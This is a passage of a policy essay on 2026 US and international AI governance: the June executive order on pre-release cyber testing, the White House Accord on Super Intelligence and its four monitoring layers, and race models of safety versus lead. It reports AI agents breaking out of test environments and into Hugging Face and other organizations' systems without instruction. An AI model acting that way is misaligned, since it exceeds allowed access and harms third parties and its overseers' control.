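Bessent seemed less sure that safety conflicted with keeping the lead. On 28 May he told a press conference that the United States wanted to keep its lead and was therefore working out "the exact calculus between innovation and safety". Unlike the officials behind Biden's memorandum, he was describing a trade-off, but he did not indicate how much of the lead he would give up for safety.

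Five days later Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the May draft except that it shortened the 90-day period to 30 days. BGR noted that it also added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations.

Much of the order is about defending computers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own systems, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share newly found software flaws and organize repairs. For frontier models, the order gave several agencies 60 days to design classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications, decides which models count as covered.

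The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than many summaries of it. The government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks. The text sets no interval before public release. Developers and officials choose the partners together, and the partners use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

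The order also keeps the clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for this language. The shorter window was a concession won between May and June, but the clause can't have been, because it was already in the draft that Trump declined to sign. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance now at BGR, thought that Sacks had won the battle of delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

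*Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, published in Transformer, compares the order with Vance's speech in Paris and concludes that capable models force governments to respond, whatever their ideology. The sequence of events supports this conclusion, since nothing else had persuaded the White House to set up reviews of models before their release. But the conclusion doesn't explain the form of the response, which depended a good deal on who telephoned the president.

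### Too strong or too weak

Dean Ball, the senior drafter of the Action Plan, called the June order a mistake and said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives his reasons. The threshold that triggers a review is classified, and most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the order covers the model they are training. He also doubted it had much benefit, and asked what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer.

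Defenders are usually expected to repair the weaknesses the model finds before attackers have a similar model. The record of Project Glasswing suggests that a month is short for this. By late May, software makers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Other critics expected the terms to become less voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that once most companies take part in a voluntary scheme, those that stay out face informal pressure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, noted that the order sets no deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered, or to approve partners afterwards. Officials could therefore delay a release by acting slowly, even though they have no legal power to forbid it. Samuel Hammond, a colleague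 of Ball's, worried less about licensing than about the NSA. He wanted the civilian testers at CAISI to examine the models instead, partly because European customers might distrust a model that an American spy agency had examined first.

Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite complaint, saying that the order was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that critics thought the order looked reassuring but changed very little about when companies release their models. Transformer welcomed the order but conceded that it covers only hacking and leaves open what happens if a model is unacceptably risky. The classified threshold may also miss some dangerous systems because, as Vinh Nguyen explained in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone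 can become a powerful cyber tool once somebody connects it to other software.

These objections conflict less than they seem to, because an order can create no legal duties and still give officials leverage over companies that want government contracts or goodwill. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by early October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the companies that mattered most were taking part. But six months after the signing there was no licensing rule, and the White House had moved further towards letting the industry police itself. Ball's fear could still come true under this president or the next, but the critics who called the order too weak had better evidence, which emerged within weeks.

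### The break-ins and the White House accord

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The June order could hardly have prevented these break-ins, because it offers developers a government review before they release a model, and the break-ins happened while companies were still testing theirs.

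A Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans from 17 to 20 September found that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures and notes that the congressional elections were weeks away. At about that time, Trump said that his administration would watch the industry closely through the Department of Justice.

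He soon chose a gentler approach. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he had just ordered agencies to use for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) set out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

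1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and ensures that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
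4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The first layer covers more dangers than the June order does. It includes alignment and unintended intrusion, which concern what a model does on its own, and it applies during training as well as after release. American companies thus promised, in a document the president also signed, to check their own models for a danger that the Action Plan had left out.

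A company that breaks its promise under the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense but proposes none. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, by then the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, stressed that the accord was only "a start". Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

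Administration officials have an argument for why the promise might hold. They told Curi that outside audits and reports to the board can have consequences under securities law as serious as those of government supervision. Presumably they meant that directors who know about a grave fault and let the company mislead investors about it may be taken to court. This could constrain companies, but it mainly protects investors. Shareholders would have little reason to sue over a fault that endangers other people but doesn't hurt the share price.

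In their May article, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that without an orderly process the White House would respond hastily to the next serious incident and would probably regulate too much. The response to the break-ins was improvised, but it took the form of a voluntary agreement.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton also became the administration's new AI czar. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, is co-chair, and the other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said in the announcement that the group would ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super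 Intelligence" and would protect the interests of all Americans (quoted in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which puts them due around the start of February 2027. It has to satisfy two camps. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models, while Sacks and Michael feared that a slowdown or new rules would reduce competition among frontier companies. *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) described Bessent's role in AI policy as central. He had also led talks with China on AI safety and national security. Trump ruled him out as czar on 25 September, saying he preferred to keep him at the Treasury, according to *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (The Straits Times, 2026). Michael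 got a seat on the task force, and Wiles will receive its report.

Bessent wanted to keep the lead as much as Sacks did, so it would be wrong to call one camp the safety camp and the other the race camp. They disagreed about whether a few weeks of review would endanger that lead, and neither side seems to have published an estimate of that risk.

Kupor told Curi that, under Trump's instructions, innovation must not get stuck and America must stay ahead while finding a safe path forward. He saw "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the main point, that "we need to win". His account includes both halves of the 2024 message but puts winning first. The country looks for safety only within the limits that winning sets, without giving up any of its lead. Kupor also argued against detailed laws, saying that rules based on today's knowledge would soon be obsolete. That is a fair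 worry in a field that changes monthly, though it applies equally to the standards that companies write for themselves.

Those standards may matter more than anything the task force recommends. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expected Clayton to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory body. Clayton oversaw a similar body, run by American stockbrokers, when he headed the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen doubted that anyone would trust six companies to define safety, choose the measurements and pick the judges. He pointed out that the brokers' body has thousands of members and an independent board, and he wanted technical experts from national laboratories and representatives of the public to have a say in the standards. He also expected the task force to ask whether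 the new body's work might weaken the American position against China, which would make the race a consideration in setting each safety standard.

### Paris, the United Nations and Beijing

Outside the United States, governments and officials spoke about danger in much stronger terms in late 2026 than they had at the Paris summit. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The text was more serious than the 2025 declaration, but far fewer governments backed it, and the United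 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), though he cannot compel them to do so.

The bluntest warning came from *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. The essay does not set policy, and China's government may be no more willing than Trump's to slow its companies down. But the case for racing has always relied on the claim that the rival will press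 ahead regardless of danger, and American officials who make that claim now have to explain why the party's own journal publishes such warnings.

### Naming, work and delay

The American government now names hacking most readily among the dangers of AI, and the accord names biological and chemical risks alongside it. Unintended behaviour by the models themselves is also a stated concern again, in both the accord and the October guidance on control incidents. Neither the June order nor the accord's four layers mention catastrophe or the possibility that people could permanently lose control. The American government now names the dangers much more fully than it did in 2025, but still less fully than the Bletchley declaration did.

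The test of work gives a more mixed result. Unlike the Action Plan, Trump's June order gave agencies deadlines, but it gave them no new money. The order is "subject to the availability of appropriations" and directs the budget office to look for existing grant programmes with spare funds. CAISI therefore had more to do on the same small budget, and companies have no new federal duties.

State lawmakers went further in May, when the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which resembles New York's RAISE Act but also requires outside audits of AI developers. Six companies promised something similar in the accord four months later. Breaking a promise to the president has milder consequences than breaking a state law, though state laws had faced the threat of federal lawsuits since Trump's December 2025 order.

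The events of May and June 2026 provide more direct evidence about the role of delay than any earlier document. Trump rejected a voluntary review period of 90 days but accepted one of 30. Sacks told journalists that the shorter period was a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases". He had an interest in presenting the signed order as a victory, but he was probably right about the effect, since developers can let the government examine a model while they finish their own preparations. If so, the White House accepted the review because it no longer expected it to delay releases.

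A company that held back a finished model for ninety days would have lost customers and revenue in that period but little or no research time, because it could have gone on training the next model. Ninety days is a large part of the lead in hacking that the British institute measured in July, but comparing the two exaggerates the loss.

According to the LessWrong analysis, officials vetoed some proposals to let more organizations use Mythos. They did so because of the danger, without a published rule. Frazier and Rozenshtein borrowed Ball's phrase "opaque and essentially lawless" to describe this sort of arrangement, in which officials and companies settle access case by case.

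OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On 1 December the AI Security Institute reported that the model had broken into the hardest of the institute's simulated company networks in every completed run. The model's safeguards were switched off for the test, the network had no active defenders, and the model started with some extra access. By the end of the year, OpenAI was selling a model that did better at simulated break-ins than the one Anthropic had withheld in April, and was relying on safeguards to prevent misuse.

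The European Union has the clearest legal power to keep a model off a market because of its risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers, The Next Web reported that month. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the break-ins, perhaps before the end of the month. Some lawyers think that the AI Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the break-ins happened. If the Commission blocked a model, European businesses would suffer from having to manage without it for a time. But Europe has no lead in frontier AI to give up, so even then no government would have done what Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 and slowed its own leading companies for the sake of safety.

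## Whether the message itself made the loss predictable

The people who took the lead-to-make-it-safe message to governments asked them to get ahead in AI first, then give up part of that lead for safety. By December 2026 the United States had worked hard at getting ahead and had given up none of its lead for safety. One explanation is that the message itself made this outcome likely, in a way a careful reader could have foreseen in 2024. If so, the people who promoted the message share some responsibility for what governments did.

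### Four premises and their weak points

The argument needs four premises:

1. A government can accept the race half and ignore the safety half.
2. The race half has richer and better organised supporters.
3. Success in a race is easier to show than success in preventing harm.
4. The safety half depends on a lead that officials can always call too small.

Together they suggest that a government will act on the race half first and keep putting off the safety half.

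The two halves are easily separated because the instruction to use a lead for safety applies only once a government has a lead. A government can follow the message for years without reaching that point. Rendall and colleagues noticed this gap in Aschenbrenner's plan. He assumed that the United States, once ahead, would regard a safety regime as an important goal, but they saw little sign that the Trump administration did. A government can also keep the safety half without the race half. The European Union, for example, has a binding safety law but no lead in frontier AI. So we can't predict which half a government will keep just from knowing that the two can be separated.

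The premise about supporters fills this gap. A race needs chips, data centres and power stations, and the companies that sell them profit at every stage. Nearly everyone would benefit from preventing a catastrophe, but few people would know that they had. The legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments keep giving up safety rules for speed because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want simple stories, and the public is "primed to see competition everywhere". For the last point he cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on people's systematic bias towards competitive strategies.

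The wealth of the race half's supporters may explain a long-run tendency, but it can't explain why American policy turned when it did. The technology companies were already rich in 2023, the year of the Bletchley declaration and Biden's reporting duty. There is also money on the safety side, since bankers were among the first to worry about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

A minister can show success by pointing to a new data centre or a sum of private investment, as Macron did in Paris with his €109 billion, but has nothing to point to when a precaution works. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, expected policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. But they also observed that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so a government can show its spending much more easily than its lead.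 Safety failures are also very visible, and after the break-ins of summer 2026 officials could demonstrate the danger by describing what had happened to Hugging Face. This premise therefore fits 2025 much better than 2026.

### A margin that officials set themselves

To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose a government wants to stay at least *m* months ahead of its rival whatever happens, and uses only the rest of its *L*-month lead for safety work. It then has *L* − *m* months for safety, or none if *L* is less than *m*.

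| Lead (*L*) | Margin (*m*) | Safety time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 6 months | 0 |
| 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 0 |

When the lead falls from 12 months to 5, the government loses a little over half of its lead and all of its safety time. A longer lead adds safety time only if the margin does not rise with it. There is good reason to expect it to rise, because the more decisive officials believe AI to be, the larger the margin they will want. According to the message, AI might be as decisive as any weapon in history. The message may therefore have raised the margin while also helping to lengthen the lead by winning support for chips and power stations.

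Uncertainty about the size of the lead makes this worse. If intelligence analysts can say only that it is between 5 and 12 months, an official who is cautious about the rival will plan for 5 and find no time for safety.

Neither Trump nor his advisers ever published a figure for how large a lead would be enough, though Bessent's "pass, fail" implies that no lead would be. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) made the same point in political terms, arguing that once an administration treats technological primacy as a national security issue, it can oppose any slowing as strategically dangerous.

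A leader could reason differently. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) imagined a country that leads in military technology and wants to stay ahead as long as possible, in a field where useful inventions will eventually run out. Its best policy might be to advance as slowly as it can while keeping "an acceptable lead". In the example, such a country would spend every month above *m*. Bostrom also described a case in which racing harder gains nothing, because secrets leak faster as the gap grows, and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner. But he did not specify what lead is acceptable, and whoever decides that also decides how much time is left for safety.

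The example counts only precautions that cause months of delay in the race. Interpretability research, screening of DNA orders, and tests that officials run while a company prepares its launch take money and effort but cause hardly any delay. A government with no months to spare can still adopt all of them, and they are roughly the measures that the United States kept in 2025 or added in 2026. The fourth premise is thus a good reason to expect that no government would accept delay. But none had accepted it in 2024 either, so governments could not later drop it.

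### What the race model assumes and finds

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled how much safety the leader of an AI race can keep without losing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

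Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

The result is simplest when every team knows the others' capabilities. If the best team leads the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

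The formula partly supports the 2024 message, since a leader with a longer lead chooses more safety. But enmity matters just as much. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.6, which means a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. The leader would have to double its lead to bring the chance back down to 40 per cent. Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei all told governments that an authoritarian victory in AI would be terrible, which in the model's terms is an argument for higher enmity. They may have been right about authoritarian governments, but they were asking for a longer lead while reducing the safety that any given lead would produce.

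At the extreme, officials might prefer almost any risk to defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. Armstrong and colleagues did not model enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than see a rival win.

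Their most surprising finding is that the race is safest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. By their formulas, two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 face a 50 per cent chance of disaster if they know neither team's capability, and about 67 per cent if they know both. With enmity of 0.5, the figures are zero and about 42 per cent. Teams that know they are close have a reason to skip precautions. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, whereas a high μ lowers it, because skipping precautions then brings little advantage.

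The model doesn't predict everything that happened after 2024. Its teams understand the danger perfectly, and a leader that is far enough ahead chooses complete safety. Trump said his country was far ahead and still refused a voluntary review of up to 90 days. Either he thought the lead was smaller than he said, or he did not think the danger justified the review. In the second case the cause was disbelief in the danger, which the model leaves out. The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker, with no government that could overrule a company.

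Later models complicate the picture. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the same risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high. On this account, a government's belief about the danger matters a great deal, and the safety half of the message could persuade it to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold a moderate pace, which is in tension with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once, without watching each other over time.

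*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested real people, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The paper concludes that people's attitudes to risk could not explain these choices without the competition. This fits the model, in which the leader has to worry about a runner-up willing to take risks. But the experiment does not show whether a speech about falling behind has the same effect as actually falling behind. A test of the message would have to give similar groups of people the race half, the safety half or both, and then ask each group how much delay it would accept.

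### Telling states that AI is decisive

The message may also have done harm merely by getting governments' attention. Bostrom defined an attention hazard as the risk of drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. He explained that there are countless ways to do harm, so anyone who wants to do it faces a long search. A country that constantly talks about defending itself against viruses shortens that search by telling its enemies that viruses are a promising weapon.

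Something similar could happen with the claim that AI will decide which states dominate the world. The claim predates 2024. By 2019, Vladimir Putin had said that the nation that rules in AI would rule the world, and Xi Jinping had committed China to becoming the dominant AI power by 2030. The company leaders and Aschenbrenner added emphasis, telling busy officials that AI, out of all the technologies competing for money, was the one to take seriously. Officials who believe this have a reason to race, whether or not they remember the warning that came with it.

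Several critics think this is what happened. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that people who feared superintelligence had spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories. He thought they were now persuading Western governments of the same thing. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blamed repeated predictions of imminent AGI for convincing the government and leading it to try to seize the technology. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

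Bostrom's concept covers only true information. If AI turns out not to be decisive, governments raced because of a mistake, and the remedy would have been to correct it. Marcus's complaint is closer to this, since he thinks the forecasts of short timelines are wrong. Silence would also have been risky. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the idea is valuable. Executives would also have struggled to raise billions for data centres without explaining their purpose.

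A message only about danger has the same problem to some degree, because anyone who learns that AI could kill everybody also learns that it is powerful. The two-part message adds a named rival and a prize. It is hard to tell how much that addition mattered, since officials who had used ChatGPT had already noticed AI.

### Race talk as an argument against rules

Scholars who study the language of the AI race disagree about which half of the message did the damage.

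Abiri blames the race half of the message. He calls its policy result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He asks whether the sacrifice improves national security, leaving aside whether AI is really an arms race, and disputes three assumptions behind it. Against the first, that a lead lasts, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Against the second, that rules slow innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Against the third, that speed makes a country safer, he argues that deregulation first gives adversaries tools for disinformation, later spreads the means to make biological weapons, and finally leads to AGI that nobody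 can control.

Abiri's point about short leads counts against Aschenbrenner as much as Vance, because a lead that disappears within months leaves no time for safety work. His point about investment is less convincing. Macron and von der Leyen spoke for one of the world's most regulated markets, and in Paris both promised to cut red tape. Abiri also dates the sacrifice to 2022, but Britain and the United States set up their safety institutes in 2023, so his account fits 2025 better than the years before it.

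Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think both halves of the message did harm. In their account, AI companies and AI safety organisations used talk of an arms race and of "existential" risks to justify faster military use of AI under weaker standards. They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr believed technologists should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks of ordinary life. No government has agreed on such a limit for AI, so developers set their own. Khlaaf and Myers West say developers have also borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", but use them without their strict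 meaning.

If the argument is right, the message itself helped governments drop its safety half, because talk of extinction made ordinary failures look minor and talk of China made them look acceptable. That is a serious possibility for military AI, the paper's subject. It explains less about the testing of commercial models, where people worried about extinction were usually the ones asking for more tests. It was also easier to call such risks speculative in 2025, before AI agents had broken into real organisations without being instructed to. The paper's complaint about missing limits holds up better. The June 2026 order relies on a classified threshold, and the accord that six companies signed in September set no numerical limit.

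Ó hÉigeartaigh has questioned whether the race exists in the form the message implied. Rendall and colleagues quote his paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", circulated in May 2025, where he describes the story of a China racing to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these people probably believe the story and that others may be exaggerating, as groups with inside knowledge and an interest in competition have done before. They also cite a 2026 paper he wrote with three co-authors on two further harms of racing: more secrecy, and less chance that American and Chinese researchers will cooperate on safety.

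The word "fiction" applies to a Chinese race for superintelligence, not to Chinese ambition in AI generally. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) themselves accepted that race rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announced aim of global leadership. Even an untrue story can have effects, and Rendall and colleagues fear that China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

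*Against the new space race* criticises likening AI to the contest for the Moon because the comparison suggests that one country will win and the rest will get nothing, and so puts pressure on governments to regulate less. White House officials made this comparison in the introduction to the Action Plan.

### What people foresaw before January 2025

All this could be hindsight, since knowing what governments did makes it easy to find a pattern in the message. What people wrote beforehand is better evidence.

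In a paper written in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race, as well as an actual race, might encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and increase the risk of conflict. They were early to see that the wording could matter. But they were assessing potential risks, which is a weaker claim than a forecast, and no government then had a safety institute whose fate they could have predicted.

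A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs was more definite, predicting that belief in a race would make everyone hurry to "deploy unsafe AI systems". It also said that the real threat would come from humans and that readers need not fear a robot uprising. In the 2026 incidents, which were not an uprising, agents attacked without anyone telling them to.

Chatham House (2023) came closest to predicting the form the change took. It warned that states in a race might side-step some ethical principles entirely, or at least come to treat them as a "stepping-stone to get ahead" rather than an end in themselves. Biden's officials defended safety testing partly as a way to preserve American leadership, and Trump's wanted interpretability research so that the armed forces could use AI fully. But the warning concerned AI ethics in general and did not single out catastrophe.

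In June 2024 Aschenbrenner himself predicted that Americans would race without restraint if their lead were only two months. Nobody has tested this forecast exactly. The British institute later measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber ability, and the United States neither paused nor abandoned all restraint.

His early critics mostly made other points. *Against Aschenbrenner* objected to his national framing of the danger. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), published three weeks after his manuscript, accused people who warned of extinction of being among the industry's biggest champions. That was a judgement about how the companies had arisen, and it implied little about what governments would do next. Rendall and colleagues list further replies, including Grace Werner's "The AI arms race isn't inevitable" of 23 August 2024 and Garrison Lovely's "China hawks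 are manufacturing an AI arms race" of 20 November. Going by their titles, these disputed whether the race was real or avoidable, and someone could be right about that without foreseeing what would happen to safety policy.

Tegmark made the boldest prediction in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, an essay online by 17 October 2024. He wrote that the West pursuing Amodei's entente "virtually guarantees that China will too", and that both sides would then almost certainly cut corners on safety. He called this a suicide race that neither side could win. He also wondered whether the argument for rapid scaling served companies that wanted to avoid regulation, but left that question aside.

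Tegmark was right that American policy would put speed first, but the order of events was different. The United States weakened its rules in January 2025 without waiting for China to join a race to superintelligence, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still doubted that China had joined one. Tegmark also did not suggest that an administration committed to dominance would set up reviews of new models within two years. His constructive argument fared better. He pointed out that countries adopt safety standards for drugs and aircraft out of self-interest rather than as a favour to other nations, and the American government's worry about its own banks and software in 2026 was self-interest of this kind.

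Landau-Taylor's article does not belong among the early warnings. It came out on 31 January 2025, eleven days after Trump had revoked Biden's order.

The general direction was therefore predictable, and several people predicted it. But in all these warnings competition reduces caution, which does not explain why testing returned or why the British institute grew. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected strong pressure against any safety measure that caused delay, but would have had little basis for predicting that the American government would stop mentioning loss of control in 2025 and start again in 2026.

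### What the message gained

Defenders of the message can reply that a safety warning that didn't mention a rival would probably have achieved very little in Trump's Washington. Vance had dismissed such warnings as hand-wringing. Yet the same administration recommended research on control, and tests for biological and cyber risks, when officials could justify them on national security grounds. Company leaders who had argued for American leadership were in the room when the president accepted the accord. On this view, the message needed its race half to be heard, and the safety measures that survived are the result.

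The events of 2023 count against the defence that governments would listen only to talk of a race. The extinction statement in May mentioned no rival, yet the Bletchley declaration, the two institutes and Biden's reporting duty all followed within about six months. This sequence does not prove that the statement caused any of them. The defence is much stronger for 2025, when the policymakers in Washington had changed.

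Another defence is that the message failed only because its conditions were vague. In 2024 hardly anyone specified how much of the lead should go to safety, what event should trigger its use, or who would decide. A more specific version might have offered companies government help with chips and power only if they passed outside tests. Or it might have required developers to stop when a model crossed a stated threshold, regardless of the lead, which would remove *L* and *m* from the calculation.

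Tegmark proposed something close to the second version. He wanted regulators to treat AGI like medicines, jet engines and nuclear reactors, whose makers have to show that the risk is below a set limit. For reactors, he put the accepted risk of a meltdown at less than 0.0001 per cent a year. Nobody yet knows how to calculate such a figure for an AI system, so his rule would in practice be a ban until somebody does. He openly accepted this, but a government that feared China would find it very hard to do so.

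Expert opinion gives some reason to think that competition responds to rules. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous capabilities as the most severe. If organisations took no further precautions, the experts put the chance that competition would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years at 16.6 per cent on average. If governments and companies adopted "pragmatic" precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent in the experts' estimates, and competition was not among them. These are opinions, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that the experts considered racing more manageable than several other dangers.

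Whether firm conditions would have lasted depends on their legal form. Biden imposed his reporting duty by executive order, so Trump could remove it on his first day. He could not do the same to state laws or the EU's AI Act. In 2024 the company leaders could have asked Congress for something equally durable, but Anthropic and Altman asked for much lighter requirements. If they had insisted on more, they might have lost some of the access that the message's defenders consider its main achievement.

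## Other explanations for the change

The structure of the message may explain why no government accepted delay, but it can't explain when policy changed. The message was much the same in October 2024, when Biden told officials to test new models, as in January 2025, when Trump revoked the order that made developers report their safety tests. The main possible explanations for the timing are the change of government in Washington, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the search for economic growth, lobbying by AI companies, and the possibility that the people who sent the message had cut out its safety half themselves.

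### A new president and a Chinese model on the same day

If the change of government was the main cause, American policy should have changed abruptly in January 2025, and other countries' policies should have changed less or later. If DeepSeek was the cause, policy should have changed after the release of its R1 model in every country that feared falling behind China, and the United States should have tightened its controls on chips. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, so timing alone can't separate the two explanations.

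Earlier promises can explain the change. The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 pledged to repeal Biden's AI order, which it called dangerous. Trump repealed it on his first day in office and signed his own order on AI dominance four days before DeepSeek's R1 sent Nvidia's shares down, so R1 came too late to cause the repeal. But the White House began asking for ideas about its new AI plan only in February, the Washington Times (2025) reported.

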